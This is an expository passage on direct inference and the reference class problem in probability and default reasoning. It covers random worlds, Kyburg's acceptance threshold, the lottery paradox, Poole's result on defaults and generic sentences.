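Suppose that 75% of birds chirp but only 30 of 100 magpies do, and that we cannot tell the magpies apart. We then have to hold the same degree of belief *v* that each of them chirps. One measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance between *v* and the truth, which is 1 for a magpie that chirps and 0 for one that does not. On average, this is

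0.3(1 − *v*)² + 0.7*v*².

Using the figure for birds, 0.75, gives an average inaccuracy of about 0.41. Using the figure for magpies, 0.3, gives 0.21, and no other value of *v* does better. Thorn proves the same for every *proper scoring rule*, a measure of accuracy under which agents expect to score best by reporting their actual degrees of belief. Using the frequency in the narrowest class we can distinguish is at least as accurate as any other policy that treats indistinguishable individuals alike.

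Thorn notes that this result does not hold if we measure inaccuracy by plain distance instead of squared distance. The average is then 0.3 + 0.4*v*, which is lowest at *v* = 0, so the best policy would be to feel certain that each magpie is silent. That looks more like a reason to reject plain distance than the argument. More importantly, the theorem concerns the total score for all the magpies, and Wallmann points out that we may care only about the best decision in one case. Wallmann quotes Pollock's answer: "But all cases are single cases." Someone who reasons this way each time will tend to be right.

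The argument also favors the narrowest class we can place the individual in, even if we have no figures for it. If Tweety is a magpie that lives in a garden, the argument supports using the frequency among garden magpies. We can use the figure for all magpies only if we have reason to expect the frequency among garden magpies to be similar.

Thorn replaces an unknown frequency with its *expected frequency*, the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. In his example, 25 of the 100 soldiers in Company B are non-commissioned officers (NCOs). Bill is in the company's ten-soldier command unit, where either 20% or 30% are NCOs. How probable is it that Bill is an NCO?

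1. Treat the command unit itself as an individual. Its reference class consists of all groups of ten soldiers from the company that include either two or three NCOs.
2. Count the groups. We can choose two of the 25 NCOs and eight of the other 75 soldiers, or three NCOs and seven others. About 51.5% of the groups have two NCOs, and 48.5% have three.
3. Take the average: 0.515 × 0.2 + 0.485 × 0.3 = 0.2485.

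The result depends little on the size of the company. For any size from 20 to two billion soldiers, it lies between 0.231 and 0.262. If we knew nothing about the proportion of NCOs in the command unit, we would average over all groups of ten and get exactly 25%, the figure for the company. The same reasoning applies to the class that contains only Bill, where the actual frequency is either 0 or 1 but the expected frequency is 25%. We can therefore use the precise figure for a wide class to estimate the frequency in a narrow one, so we no longer have to choose between that figure and a vague one for the narrow class.

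Wallmann agrees with the answer when we know nothing about the narrower class, but not with the reasoning. If the command unit's proportion is either 20% or 50%, Thorn's method gives 0.246. If it is either 20% or 60%, the answer falls to 0.216, even though the higher possibility has risen. This is not absurd, since 60% is further from the company's 25% and therefore harder to believe. But the method becomes extreme for larger groups. With 1,000 soldiers, a unit of 100, and a proportion of either 20% or 40%, the answer is 0.200, so we would be practically certain that the proportion was not 40%.

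This happens because Thorn counts arbitrary groups of soldiers. About 95% of groups of 100 would have between 17% and 33% NCOs. The classes for which people collect statistics vary much more. Smoking rates in the United States, for example, differ greatly with age, education and poverty. As Wallmann explains, we usually pick out a class because we suspect that membership makes a difference, and we are often right. Wallmann extends the criticism to every approach that relies on counting combinations, including random worlds, and the same problem arose with the urns.

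Wallmann would instead look at the classes that people actually use in direct inference and measure how far their frequencies typically lie from those of the wider classes around them. This *natural distribution* would serve as a Bayesian prior for the frequency in the narrower class, and we would update this prior on a sample from that class. With a small sample, the wider class's frequency would still strongly influence the answer, but its influence would fade as the sample grew, without the sudden switch in Kyburg's rules. This is probably the best treatment of vague figures, because it takes account of how they arose. If 8 of 16 sampled individuals have a property, the true frequency is much more likely to be near 50% than near 10%, but an interval gives no value in it more weight than another. However, nobody has worked out the natural distribution, and Wallmann leaves this to further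 research.

Wallmann also reports a more cautious rule from the philosopher Jon Williamson, which minimizes an agent's worst-case expected loss. If a sample suggests a frequency of 25%, but we can only be confident that the true frequency lies between 10% and 40%, Williamson recommends a degree of belief of 0.4, the value in that range closest to one half. The random worlds method also gives the end of an interval closest to one half, so an agent might accept its result out of caution, without believing that all worlds are equally likely.

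### Figures for a class that is too narrow

Bacchus and colleagues adapt an example from a 1992 paper by Goodwin. We know that 90% of birds chirp and that 20% of moody magpies do. Tweety is a magpie, and we do not know whether she is moody. Most theories of direct inference use a class only if we know that the individual belongs to it. They therefore ignore the figure for moody magpies and use the figure for birds, which gives a degree of belief of 0.9 that Tweety chirps.

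Goodwin objects that Tweety may well be moody, since for all we know most magpies are. Ignoring the 20% figure for moody magpies means assuming that magpies are generally not moody, which nothing we know supports. Bacchus and colleagues agree, and random worlds gives a degree of belief below 0.9. They do not state the value, but maximizing entropy gives about 0.83. In the most numerous kind of world, about 15% of magpies are moody, and birds other than moody magpies chirp slightly more than 90% of the time, which keeps the rate for all birds at 90%.

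Goodwin's objection seems right about the direction of the change, since evidence that some magpies rarely chirp is a reason to expect less chirping from magpies. But the size of the change depends on the 15%, which comes only from counting worlds. If we learned that 1% of magpies are moody, the answer would go back to just under 0.9.

The figure for a narrower class does not always matter. The statistic about jaundiced patients with a fever did not change the 0.8 for Eric, because the doctor also had a figure for all jaundiced patients, which already includes those with a fever. We have no figure for magpies as a whole, only one for a wider class and one for a narrower class.

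This is why Bacchus and colleagues did not want random worlds to apply *pure inheritance*, which looks only at wider classes, to ordinary statistics. If we replace the percentages with default rules, the conflict disappears. Suppose birds typically chirp and moody magpies typically do not. Moody magpies must then be a vanishing proportion of birds. Magpies as a whole are not a vanishing proportion of birds, so almost no magpies are moody, and we conclude that Tweety chirps.

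### Classes that overlap

Bacchus and colleagues consider overlapping classes the most important kind of conflict, because we usually know several things about a person. Fred has high cholesterol, and 15% of people with high cholesterol get heart disease. If we know nothing else relevant, all the theories give 0.15. Now we learn that Fred is also a heavy smoker and that 9% of heavy smokers get heart disease. We have no figures for heavy smokers with high cholesterol.

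The axioms of probability do not resolve the conflict, because the proportion among heavy smokers with high cholesterol could be anything from 0 to 1, whatever the proportions in the two classes. Reichenbach's advice was to draw no conclusion and collect data on the people who belong to both classes. Pollock's early theory also yields no conclusion, because the two inferences defeat each other. *The y-function* calls this "collective defeat". Kyburg's 1983 system assigns the interval [0, 1]. Thorn calls Bacchus's 1990 theory *credulous*, meaning that an agent may adopt either of the conflicting conclusions. Kyburg and Teng later chose the smallest interval that covers both figures, which for Fred is [0.09, 0.15].

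Withholding a conclusion is honest, but Bacchus and colleagues object that the doctor still needs guidance. It is also strange that learning more about Fred should take us from 0.15 to complete ignorance. The covering interval avoids this, but it assumes the answer lies between the two figures. Pollock (2007), in *Probable Probabilities*, gives an example in which it probably does not. Bernard has tested positive on two unrelated tests for a rare disease. Together, the two results should make the disease more likely than either would alone, so the probability should lie above the interval.

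Random worlds always combines the figures, and Bacchus and colleagues derive a simple formula for classes that barely overlap. Their example is Dick, the Quaker and Republican, whose full name is Richard Nixon. Suppose that a proportion α of Quakers and a proportion β of Republicans are pacifists, and that Nixon is the only person who is both a Quaker and a Republican. The degree of belief that he is a pacifist is

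αβ / (αβ + (1 − α)(1 − β)).

We can check this by counting. Suppose there are ten Quakers and ten Republicans, eight of each are pacifists, and only Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. If Nixon is a pacifist, so are seven of the other nine Quakers and seven of the other nine Republicans. There are 36 ways to choose each seven, which makes 36 × 36 = 1,296 arrangements. If Nixon is not a pacifist, eight of the other nine in each class are, which makes 9 × 9 = 81 arrangements. The degree of belief that Nixon is a pacifist is therefore 1,296/1,377, or about 0.94. The formula gives the same value, and it still holds if more people belong to both classes, provided they are a vanishing proportion of each.

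This is a special case of Dempster's rule, which Ginsberg used to combine default rules. Bacchus and colleagues suggest that classes that barely overlap provide the independent evidence the rule requires, since the two figures come from almost entirely different people. If β is 0.5, the answer is α. If α is above 0.5 and β is below it, the answer lies between them.

If Quakers are typically pacifists, α is 1. The degree of belief that Nixon is a pacifist is then 1 for any β above 0, so a default rule always overrides an ordinary statistic. This can go too far. If 99% of Quakers and 1% of Republicans were pacifists, the formula would give 0.5, but rounding the 99% up to "typically" raises the result to 1.

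When two default rules conflict and their tolerances can differ, the method gives no single degree of belief. Suppose Quakers typically are pacifists and Republicans typically are not. Then α is 1 − τ₁ and β is τ₂, where τ₁ and τ₂ are small tolerances, and the formula gives roughly τ₂/(τ₁ + τ₂). This is about 0.91 if τ₁ is 0.001 and τ₂ is 0.01, and about 0.09 if the tolerances are swapped. Only their ratio matters, so the degree of belief has no limit as both tolerances shrink. Bacchus and colleagues compare this to the two extensions that default logic produces for Nixon. They count it as an advantage that their method shows what information is missing, namely which rule has rarer exceptions. If both rules have the same tolerance, the degree of belief is 0.5.

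Thorn's formal solution reaches the same formula by direct inference, without counting worlds. Suppose Robert lives in a south-facing apartment on the third floor of a building where 60% of the residents of south-facing apartments own a car, and 40% of third-floor residents do. Thorn uses the class of pairs that match a south-side resident with a third-floor resident, where either both own a car or neither does. The pair (Robert, Robert) belongs to this class. Both people own a car in 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 of all south-side and third-floor pairs, and neither does in 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so both own a car in half of the pairs in the class. Thorn argues that this class is more specific than either of the original classes, so direct inference should use it and conclude that the probability that Robert owns a car is 0.5. He thinks Kyburg and Teng should accept this, since they also prefer more specific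 classes.

A referee pointed out to Thorn that we can also form triples that count one of the classes twice. If the frequencies are 0.75 and 0.25, pairs give 0.5, but triples that count the second class twice give 0.25, and the class of triples is more specific still. Even a single class with a frequency of 0.6 yields 9/13, or about 0.69, if we pair it with itself. Thorn shows that we can avoid such results by setting some upper limit on group size, but he knows of no direct argument for a limit. The trouble seems to be that (Robert, Robert) is not a typical pair, because its two members match by being the same person, while the members of other pairs match by coincidence.

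### What the general rate changes

For Robert and Nixon the formula gives sensible answers, but for Fred it gives

(0.15 × 0.09) / (0.15 × 0.09 + 0.85 × 0.91) ≈ 0.017.

So a heavy smoker with high cholesterol, such as Fred, would be much less likely to get heart disease than heavy smokers or people with high cholesterol in general. This estimate is worse than none, because a doctor who treats patients with a risk above 10% would send Fred home.

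Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to Fred, because many heavy smokers have high cholesterol. If the knowledge base contains only the two figures and no information about the overlap, maximizing entropy gives about 0.05, which is still below both figures.

The knowledge base doesn't include the rate of heart disease in the general population, and without it nearly all worlds have a rate far higher than the real one. In the worlds that give the answer of 0.05, about 26% of all people get heart disease, so the rates of 15% for people with high cholesterol and 9% for smokers make both conditions look protective. In the formula for classes that barely overlap, the rate that counts as neutral evidence is even higher, at 50%, because in nearly all worlds half of the people outside the two classes have the property.

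To see the effect of the general rate, assume for illustration that 5% of all people get heart disease. Assume also that smoking and high cholesterol are independent among people who get heart disease, and independent among those who do not. We can then work with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Fred's odds are the odds for people with high cholesterol times the odds for heavy smokers, divided by the odds for people in general:

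(0.15/0.85) × (0.09/0.91) / (0.05/0.95) ≈ 0.33.

The probability is then about 0.25, higher than both figures, as we would expect from two risk factors. Random worlds gives the same answer if we add the general rate to the knowledge base, because the independence we assumed holds in the worlds with the highest entropy. Bacchus and colleagues mention that Shastri had already used maximum entropy in 1989 to combine the figures for two classes when the general rate is also known. So Fred's case does not refute the random-worlds method. But if a user leaves out a familiar fact, the method can give a definite answer in the wrong direction without indicating that anything is missing.

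Pollock's later theory includes the general rate from the start. If the rates in two classes are *r* and *s*, and the general rate is *a*, it is reasonable by default to expect the rate among people who belong to both classes to be

*rs*(1 − *a*) / (*a*(1 − *r* − *s*) + *rs*).

For Fred, this is again 0.25. Pollock's reason is also combinatorial. Nearly all sets with the given frequencies have an overlap whose frequency is very close to this value, and the larger the sets, the closer it is.

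Pollock's and Thorn's solutions give different answers in the example of Bernard, who tests positive on two tests. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has the disease and that, for each test, 10% of those who test positive have it. Pollock's formula gives Bernard a probability of about 0.93. Thorn's gives 0.012, so the second positive test would lower the probability from 10% to about 1%. Adding the general rate would not change Thorn's answer, because he thinks that the class of pairs overrides the general population, which is a wider class. The fall in probability after a second positive test is a strong reason to reject his solution for rare properties, even though he derives it from the preference for specific classes that nearly everyone shares.

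Thorn objects that Pollock's reasoning makes us nearly certain of the frequency in the overlap even though we have never observed anyone in it. Wallmann's point about arbitrary sets supports this objection, which also applies to random worlds when the overlap is not tiny. Thorn also objects that the general rate leads to peculiar results. If 1% of all objects have some property, and half the members of each of two classes have it, Pollock's formula gives 0.99 for the overlap. This is less peculiar than Thorn suggests, because belonging to either class raises the odds from 1:99 to 1:1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both together should raise the odds to 99:1.

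The objection does show that we have to choose the general population with care. Thorn gives the example of gun owners, who are a tiny fraction of all objects but not of all adults. If the figures for Fred came from a study of people over 60, in which the general rate was 12%, his probability would be 0.11 instead of 0.25. So combining two reference classes requires a third, the population that both figures describe. The calculation also assumes independence. If heavy smokers tend to have high cholesterol whether or not they get heart disease, the two figures partly reflect the same people, and 0.25 is probably too high. Data on people in both classes would settle this, as Reichenbach said, and later methods that learn predictions for many classes at once are designed to get more out of such data.

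Kyburg and the random-worlds method also disagree when the figures are equal. Morgan is a Republican and a banker, and 20% of Republicans and 20% of bankers are pacifists. Kyburg's strength rule gives 0.2, since the two intervals do not conflict. Bacchus and colleagues regard the figures as two pieces of evidence that Morgan is not a pacifist, so the random-worlds method gives a degree of belief below 0.2. The table shows how the values for Morgan and Fred depend on the rest of the knowledge base. The last two rows assume independence, as in the calculation for Fred.

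| What else we know | Morgan (20% and 20%) | Fred (15% and 9%) |
|---|---|---|
| The classes barely overlap | 0.06 | 0.017 |
| Nothing | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| The general rate is 5% | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| The general rate is 20% | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Kyburg's answer for Morgan is right if 20% of the whole population are pacifists, because being a Republican or a banker then makes no difference. If pacifists are rarer than that, both memberships are evidence that Morgan is one. Kyburg's rule doesn't take this into account, because it prefers the more specific classes and ignores the figure for the general population. The rule is also sensitive to small changes in the figures. If 21% of bankers were pacifists instead of 20%, the two classes would conflict, and the probability that Morgan is a pacifist in Kyburg's 1983 system would change from exactly 0.2 to [0, 1].

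## Are defaults statistics, and when may a probable conclusion be accepted?

A theory's result for Fred or Morgan is a number, but people who reason by default want a statement they can use as a premise in further reasoning. According to *Sequential Thresholds* (2013), the uncertainty in a probability calculation lies in the conclusion, whereas in default reasoning it lies in the step that leads to the conclusion.

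The simplest rule is to accept a statement once its probability is high enough. Kyburg proposed this rule in 1961, and in the same book he gave the example that has led most people to reject it.

### The lottery paradox

Suppose that "high enough" means a probability of at least 0.99, and that a fair lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner.

1. We may accept any statement with a probability of at least 0.99.
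2. The probability that ticket 1 loses is 0.99, so we accept that it loses. For the same reason, we accept that ticket 2 loses, and so on up to ticket 100.
3. If we accept two statements, we may accept that both are true.
4. By applying step 3 repeatedly, we accept that all 100 tickets lose.
5. We know that one ticket wins.

The last two steps contradict each other. Raising the threshold does not help, because a larger lottery produces the same contradiction. For a threshold of 1 − ε, a lottery with 1/ε tickets is large enough.

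According to *The Collapse of Collective Defeat* (1992), the lottery paradox was one reason researchers in artificial intelligence concentrated on default logics and other non-numerical methods, but the same problem arises there. In Reiter's default logic, the rule "assume that a ticket loses unless you know otherwise" leads to 100 extensions, each with a different winner. In *Probabilistic Inference and Non-Monotonic Inference*, Kyburg (2013) objects that 100 different stories are no use to someone making a plan. In circumscription, each ticket wins in one of the most normal worlds, so the agent concludes nothing about any particular ticket. This avoids the contradiction but loses one of the most ordinary uses of default reasoning, since, as Bacchus and colleagues point out, people who buy a lottery ticket should go on living as if they will not win.

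Other authors kept the threshold and added conditions to prevent the contradiction. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (Kyburg, 2013) reviews several of these attempts. Keith Lehrer proposed that we accept a statement only if it is more probable than any statement that conflicts with it. Suppose the tickets in a lottery have slightly different chances. We accept that the least likely ticket loses, then that the next one does, and so on until we accept that the one remaining ticket wins. With 100 tickets, its chance of winning may be barely more than 1%. Another option is to go through the tickets in some order and accept that each one loses, as long as this is consistent with what we have already accepted. We then conclude that the last ticket wins, so the winner depends on the order.

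Pollock's theory accepts none of the statements about individual tickets, because the arguments for them defeat one another. He attributed the problem to the tickets not being independent, since each losing ticket makes the others more likely to win. He therefore distinguished the lottery from the *preface paradox*, in which an author believes every statement in a book but writes in the preface that the book surely contains a mistake. Kyburg replies, citing work by Goodwin and Neufeld, that the tickets in many state lotteries are independent and that the paradox arises for them too. Doerpmund (1997), in *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning*, argues that Pollock's theory fails on the lottery for the same reason as the nonmonotonic logics.

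### Kyburg's threshold

Kyburg gives up step 3. We may accept that ticket 1 loses and that ticket 2 loses, but this does not always entitle us to accept that both lose.

His threshold depends on what is at stake. Suppose the ratio of costs to benefits in some range of decisions always lies between 1:3 and 3:1. If a statement has probability 0.75, a bet against it is worth taking only at odds better than three to one. No decision in this range offers such odds, so we act as if the statement were certain. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird puts a top on the cage and does not think about betting. If a suspicious-looking stranger offers two to one that the bird can't fly, the offer is evidence that something is wrong, and the conclusion that Tweety can fly may no longer be acceptable.

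Kyburg (1989), in *Evidential and Practical Certainty*, distinguishes two bodies of knowledge. One contains the evidence that we do not question for the moment, such as measurements and error rates. The other contains every statement whose probability, given that evidence, exceeds the threshold. Suppose a surveyor measures a distance as 23.40 with a method whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. If three standard deviations are enough for practical certainty, the surveyor accepts that the distance is between 23.25 and 23.55, and an engineer can design a bridge on that assumption. A second measurement of 23.50 changes the accepted range to about 23.34 to 23.56. We calculate the probabilities for further decisions from the accepted statements, so an accepted statistic about birds can be the basis for a degree of belief about Tweety.

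Giving up step 3 does not mean giving up logic. Anything that follows from one accepted statement is at least as probable as that statement, so we may accept it too. For *k* premises, the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of their separate chances of being false. If each premise has a probability of at least 1 − ε, then

P(all *k* premises are true) ≥ 1 − *k*ε.

With a threshold of 0.99, a conclusion from ten premises therefore has a probability of at least 0.90. Deriving a contradiction takes at least 100 premises, the number of tickets in the lottery.

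The accepted statements still cannot all be true. Kyburg considers this harmless because no single one of them contradicts itself, and he thinks anyone who makes measurements is in the same position. Suppose a technician measures blood sugar, and each result has a chance of less than 0.001 of being off by more than 0.05 units. The technician must rely on each result, but after a million measurements must also believe that at least one is off by more than that. There is no particular result to reject, so removing the inconsistency would mean distrusting all of them. The example is convincing because nobody would advise the technician to do that.

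Default rules do not represent the gradual loss of confidence that comes from combining probable conclusions. Tenenberg and Weber's *A Statistical Solution to the Qualification Problem* discusses a car that starts 95% of the time. If each start is independent, the car will start twice in a row about 90% of the time and three times in a row about 86% of the time. By the fourteenth attempt, it has probably failed at least once. With the default rule "if you turn the key, the car starts", we conclude that the car will start every time and the battery will never die, so we have no reason to own jumper cables.

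The drawback of Kyburg's solution is that a program has to keep track of how many uncertain premises it uses. If a plan depends on 30 statements, each accepted at 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is guaranteed only to be at least 0.70. Kyburg also admits that committed users of probability will see acceptance as a rough approximation to calculating the expected value of each action. He replies that the full calculation may be too much work, and that only building both kinds of system would show which is better.

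### The random-worlds answers

The random-worlds method keeps step 3, since its default conclusions satisfy the And rule. It avoids the paradox by setting a much higher standard for a default conclusion than any threshold below 1.

If the knowledge base states that there are *N* tickets with one winner, and that Eric has a ticket, the degree of belief that Eric wins is 1/*N*, and the degree of belief that somebody wins is 1. With 100 tickets, the degree of belief that Eric loses is 0.99, so his losing is not a default conclusion. "Tickets typically lose" would be inconsistent with this knowledge base, because one ticket in 100 is not a vanishing proportion. Bacchus and colleagues do not consider this a serious problem, because the method can still express that Eric is very unlikely to win. But this leaves open whether Eric may plan on losing, and to answer that the agent needs something like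 Kyburg's threshold.

Suppose instead that the agent knows only that the number of tickets is large. In almost all worlds, about half of the domain holds a ticket, so the number of tickets grows with the domain and the degree of belief that Eric wins shrinks to 0. The degree of belief that somebody wins is still 1. We may conclude by default that Eric loses, that Tom loses, and that any fixed number of named people all lose. We may not conclude that everybody loses, because "everybody" covers more and more people as the domain grows. The logician Vladimir Lifschitz had thought it difficult for a default system to conclude that each person loses without concluding that everyone does, but the method does this without a special rule.

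The degree of belief of 0 is an idealization, because every real lottery has a finite number of tickets. Taken literally, it would mean that Eric should give the ticket away.

### When every kind of bird is exceptional

Poole (1990), in *The Effect of Knowledge on Belief*, shows that ordinary default rules lead to the same problem as the lottery, even when we are reasoning about only one individual.

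Suppose a knowledge base lists every kind of bird and contains the rules that birds typically fly, are of a certain size, and nest in trees. All we know about Tweety is that she is a bird. She presumably flies, so she is not an emu or a penguin; she is presumably of normal size, so she is not a hummingbird; and she presumably nests in a tree, so she is not a sandpiper. If every kind except the canary is unusual in some way, we conclude that Tweety is a canary. If canaries are unusual too, we have ruled out every kind of bird, and most systems then no longer conclude that Tweety flies. Poole thinks this is the normal situation in large knowledge bases, since we distinguish kinds of bird because each is unusual in some way.

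He proves that no default system can meet all five requirements in the table below. Suppose the rules are that birds typically have property 1, property 2, and so on up to property *n*, and it is a fact that no bird has all *n*. If we learn that Tweety is a bird, direct inference for defaults lets us conclude that she has each property. The And rule then lets us conclude that she has all of them, which contradicts the fact.

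| Requirement | Systems that give it up |
|---|---|
| Direct inference for defaults | Circumscription, systems that accept only what holds in every extension, Pollock's theory |
| The And rule | Many systems that use probabilities, and systems that accept anything that holds in at least one extension |
| The language can express facts such as "no bird has all these properties" | Inheritance networks |
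| Conclusions are consistent with the facts | Acceptance above a threshold |
| Users may add any default rules that do not directly contradict each other | ε-semantics, random worlds |

Poole's table entry for thresholds is consistent with Kyburg's own description. Because Kyburg refuses to combine accepted statements, he ends up accepting statements that cannot all be true. The random-worlds entry comes from Bacchus and colleagues. In their interpretation, each exceptional kind of bird must be a vanishing proportion of all birds, and finitely many vanishing proportions cannot add up to the whole. They regard the resulting inconsistency as useful because it shows the user that the rules cannot all be true.

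The strength of this reply depends on how many rules there are. Suppose each rule may fail for up to 10% of birds, and that members of an exceptional kind always break the rule they are exceptions to. Then the kinds that do not fly together make up at most 10% of birds, as do the kinds of unusual size. With three rules, exceptional kinds can cover at most 30% of birds. If they cover all birds, at least one of the rules must fail for at least a third of them, and the warning is justified.

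Facts about real birds partly support the reply. There are roughly 50 billion wild birds, and far fewer than 1% of them cannot fly. But there are also more than 20 billion chickens, which can barely fly, so "birds typically fly" comes close to "almost all birds fly" only if we leave out poultry. "Birds typically nest in trees" is even further from "almost all", because ducks, gulls, larks and many other common birds nest on the ground. Anyone using that rule should replace it with a proportion.

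With many rules, however, the warning can be a false alarm. No species makes up more than a few per cent of wild birds, so for each species it is true by any everyday standard that wild birds typically do not belong to it. Yet every wild bird belongs to some species. These thousands of rules are all true with a tolerance of 5%, but they become inconsistent when the tolerances shrink to 0. No world then fits the knowledge base, so the method gives no degrees of belief, even on questions unrelated to birds.

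Poole makes a related objection to ε-semantics. If we take its definition seriously, we can use it only when exceptions are infinitesimally rare, which he thinks rules out "birds fly". His other example is a typical house. We expect the house's total size and the size of each room to be normal, but the room sizes may not add up to the total, because a typical house has some room that is larger than normal.

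Bacchus and colleagues mention a solution that Koller and Halpern proposed in 1992. Under their proposal, "almost all" means arbitrarily close to 1 whenever that is consistent, and otherwise within a tolerance large enough to make the rules consistent. The user can then keep Poole's rules, but a default conclusion no longer always has a degree of belief of 1, so the And rule can fail, as it does for Kyburg.

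### Rules that do not report frequencies

All these solutions treat "birds typically fly" as a claim about how many birds fly. That reading does not fit the defaults McCarthy describes as conventions or policies, and Bacchus and colleagues accept that different uses of default rules need different interpretations.

Poole gives an example that shows how much the interpretation of a default matters. A detective's rule is that anyone with a motive who may be guilty, for all the detective knows, is a suspect. If Pete and Mary both have motives and the detective learns that one of them is innocent, but not which, both should remain suspects. But if the rule is that a bird flies unless we know that it is an emu, and we learn that either Tweety or Polly is an emu, we should not conclude that both fly. The detective's rule is about how to treat people and may be a good one even if most suspects are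 innocent, so it would be wrong to interpret it statistically.

Evidence about language raises a broader doubt. *Generic sentences* are general statements about a kind without a word such as "all" or "most", like "ducks lay eggs". The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie has argued that their truth does not depend on any one proportion. In experiments by Sangeet Khemlani, Leslie and colleagues, adults accepted "ducks lay eggs" and "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although they knew that many ducks do not lay eggs and that most mosquitoes do not carry the virus (fewer than 1% do). The same adults rejected "books are paperbacks" and "Canadians are right-handed", although they knew that most books and most Canadians fit the description. So a high proportion is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to accept a generic sentence.

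On Leslie's account, a generic about a characteristic feature of a kind, such as how it reproduces, requires only that some members have the feature. A generic about a dangerous or striking property, such as "sharks attack bathers", requires that some members have it and others are disposed to have it. Any other generic requires that almost all members have the property. In every case, the exceptions must also lack the property without having a positive alternative to it. "Ducks lay eggs" meets this condition because drakes merely lay no eggs. "Books are paperbacks" sounds false because hardbacks have a different kind of cover.

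In a 2010 study, Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman asked participants about invented animals, so that they could not rely on what they already knew. In one task, participants learned what percentage of "lorches" had purple feathers and judged whether "lorches have purple feathers" was true. In the other, they read the sentence and estimated the percentage. Participants often accepted the sentence when the figure was only 10% or 30%, but those given the sentence estimated that more than 90% of lorches had purple feathers. When the sentence began with "most", there was no such gap. Participants also accepted generic sentences about dangerous or distinctive properties more readily than similar ones about ordinary properties.

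Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022), in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, suggest that this asymmetry may help to explain how stereotypes spread, since a speaker needs little evidence for a claim that the listener takes to be about nearly everyone. Their experiments, which also covered invented groups of people, found the asymmetry for both dangerous and neutral properties. The paper also notes small differences between social and animal kinds in how much acceptance depended on the percentage. Reminding people of exceptions seems to have little effect, since Polish readers accepted plural generics about as often after a passage that stressed exceptions as after a neutral one.

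The results are awkward for anyone who builds a knowledge base from what people say. Someone who records "lorches have purple feathers" as "nearly all lorches have purple feathers" interprets the sentence as the participants did when they heard it. But the speaker may have meant that 30% do, and a program that treats the rule as a proportion close to 1 will then be badly wrong about lorches.

### The case for frequencies

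Some theorists reply that generics can be comparisons of frequency. On this view, "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true because mosquitoes carry it more often than the other insects we might have in mind. A generic can therefore be statistical and true even when under 1% of the kind has the property.

Comparative generics, however, are no use as default rules. Nobody who sees a mosquito concludes that it carries the virus, and nobody concludes that a duck of unknown sex lays eggs. Conversely, "Canadians are right-handed" sounds wrong, yet we would be right to expect a Canadian we have never met to be right-handed. The experiments therefore show that we cannot read default rules off English sentences, but not that the rules we use to draw conclusions about individuals are independent of frequencies. If most birds we met did not fly, it would be a mistake to expect Tweety to fly, whatever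 we thought about the sentence "birds fly".

Kyburg replies that default rules rest on frequencies, either actual or hypothetical, and he thinks hypothetical ones can probably account for any judgments of "typicality" that do not match actual figures. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes objected in 1969 that we rarely have the statistics. Kyburg answers that we can get them in many ways. We can count a sample, rely on someone else's count, or derive a figure from other generalizations. He gives the example of a newly minted coin that will be tossed once and then destroyed. No statistics exist for this coin, but we know enough about coins to infer that it would land heads about half the time if it were tossed often.

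The reply works well for the coin because the hypothetical frequency follows from actual ones. It is weaker when we have nothing to derive the frequency from. If we can always imagine a population in which a rule holds for almost every member, calling the rule a hypothetical frequency doesn't help us decide when to trust it. No population of suspects, real or imagined, makes the detective's rule correct.

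Kyburg was also less attached to default conclusions than this defence suggests. He doubted that in most contexts he would be practically certain that a random bird flies or that a random Quaker is a pacifist, and he would want to know the odds before betting on either. If something serious depended on whether Tweety can fly, he would rather know even a vague figure for the proportion of birds that fly than know that birds "typically" do. For such decisions, a rough proportion, such as 70% to 95%, is more useful in a knowledge base than a default rule. The agent then has to give up the And rule.

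## Does the choice of language bring the reference class problem back?

The random-worlds method does not require choosing a reference class, but it does require choosing a vocabulary for expressing what the agent knows. The vocabulary determines which worlds are counted, so changing it can change the answer even when the agent's knowledge stays the same. Critics had long made this complaint about maximum entropy. It suggests that the reference class problem has only moved from the choice of a class to the choice of a language.

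Bacchus and colleagues give the example of an agent who knows nothing about a certain object. If "white" is the only predicate, the object is white in half of the worlds, so the degree of belief that it is white is 1/2. If we add the predicates "red" and "blue", along with the statement that anything not white is either red or blue but not both, every object has three possible colours. The object is then white in only a third of the worlds, so the degree of belief falls to 1/3, even though the agent has learned nothing about how common white things are.

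Splitting the property we are asking about has the opposite effect. In an example from Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, maximum entropy gives "colourful" a probability of 1/2 when it is the only word. If "colourful" instead means "red, blue or green", and an object may have several of these colours, the probability rises to 7/8, because only one of the eight combinations is colourless.

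Bacchus and colleagues' other example shows that some answers do not move. Suppose we know that about half of all birds fly and that Tweety is a bird, and we know nothing about Opus. We can write this with the predicates "bird" and "flies", or with "bird" and "flying bird", adding in the second case that all flying birds are birds. The first language distinguishes four kinds of individual and the second only three, because it has no word for things that fly and are not birds. In nearly all worlds the kinds are about equally common, which already fits the statistic that half of birds fly:

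| Kind of individual | "Bird" and "flies" | "Bird" and "flying bird" |
|---|---|---|
| Bird that flies | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Bird that does not fly | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not a bird | 1/4 + 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Degree of belief that Opus is a bird | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Degree of belief that Tweety flies | (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2 | (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2 |

Tweety's figure is the same in both languages even without the round numbers. If 90% of birds fly, maximizing entropy gives 0.9 for Tweety in both, but 0.41 for Opus in one and 0.58 in the other. Opus's answer comes only from counting kinds, while Tweety's comes from a statistic in the knowledge base, and the argument for direct inference works whatever other predicates the language has.

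Many of the method's more ambitious answers depend on the choice of language, as its answer about Opus does. The degree of belief that Clyde is black drops from 0.47 to 0.32 if our language divides animals that are not black into brown and white ones. The degree of belief that Fred, the heavy smoker with high cholesterol, has heart disease was 0.05 when the knowledge base contained only the two statistics. If the language divides people without heart disease into three exclusive kinds, about which we have no figures, maximizing entropy gives 0.08, and with ten kinds it gives 0.12. Two doctors with the same statistics and different lists of diagnoses would therefore disagree about Fred. Kyburg had to decide which sets could serve as reference classes, and this method similarly requires someone to decide how finely to divide people without heart disease.

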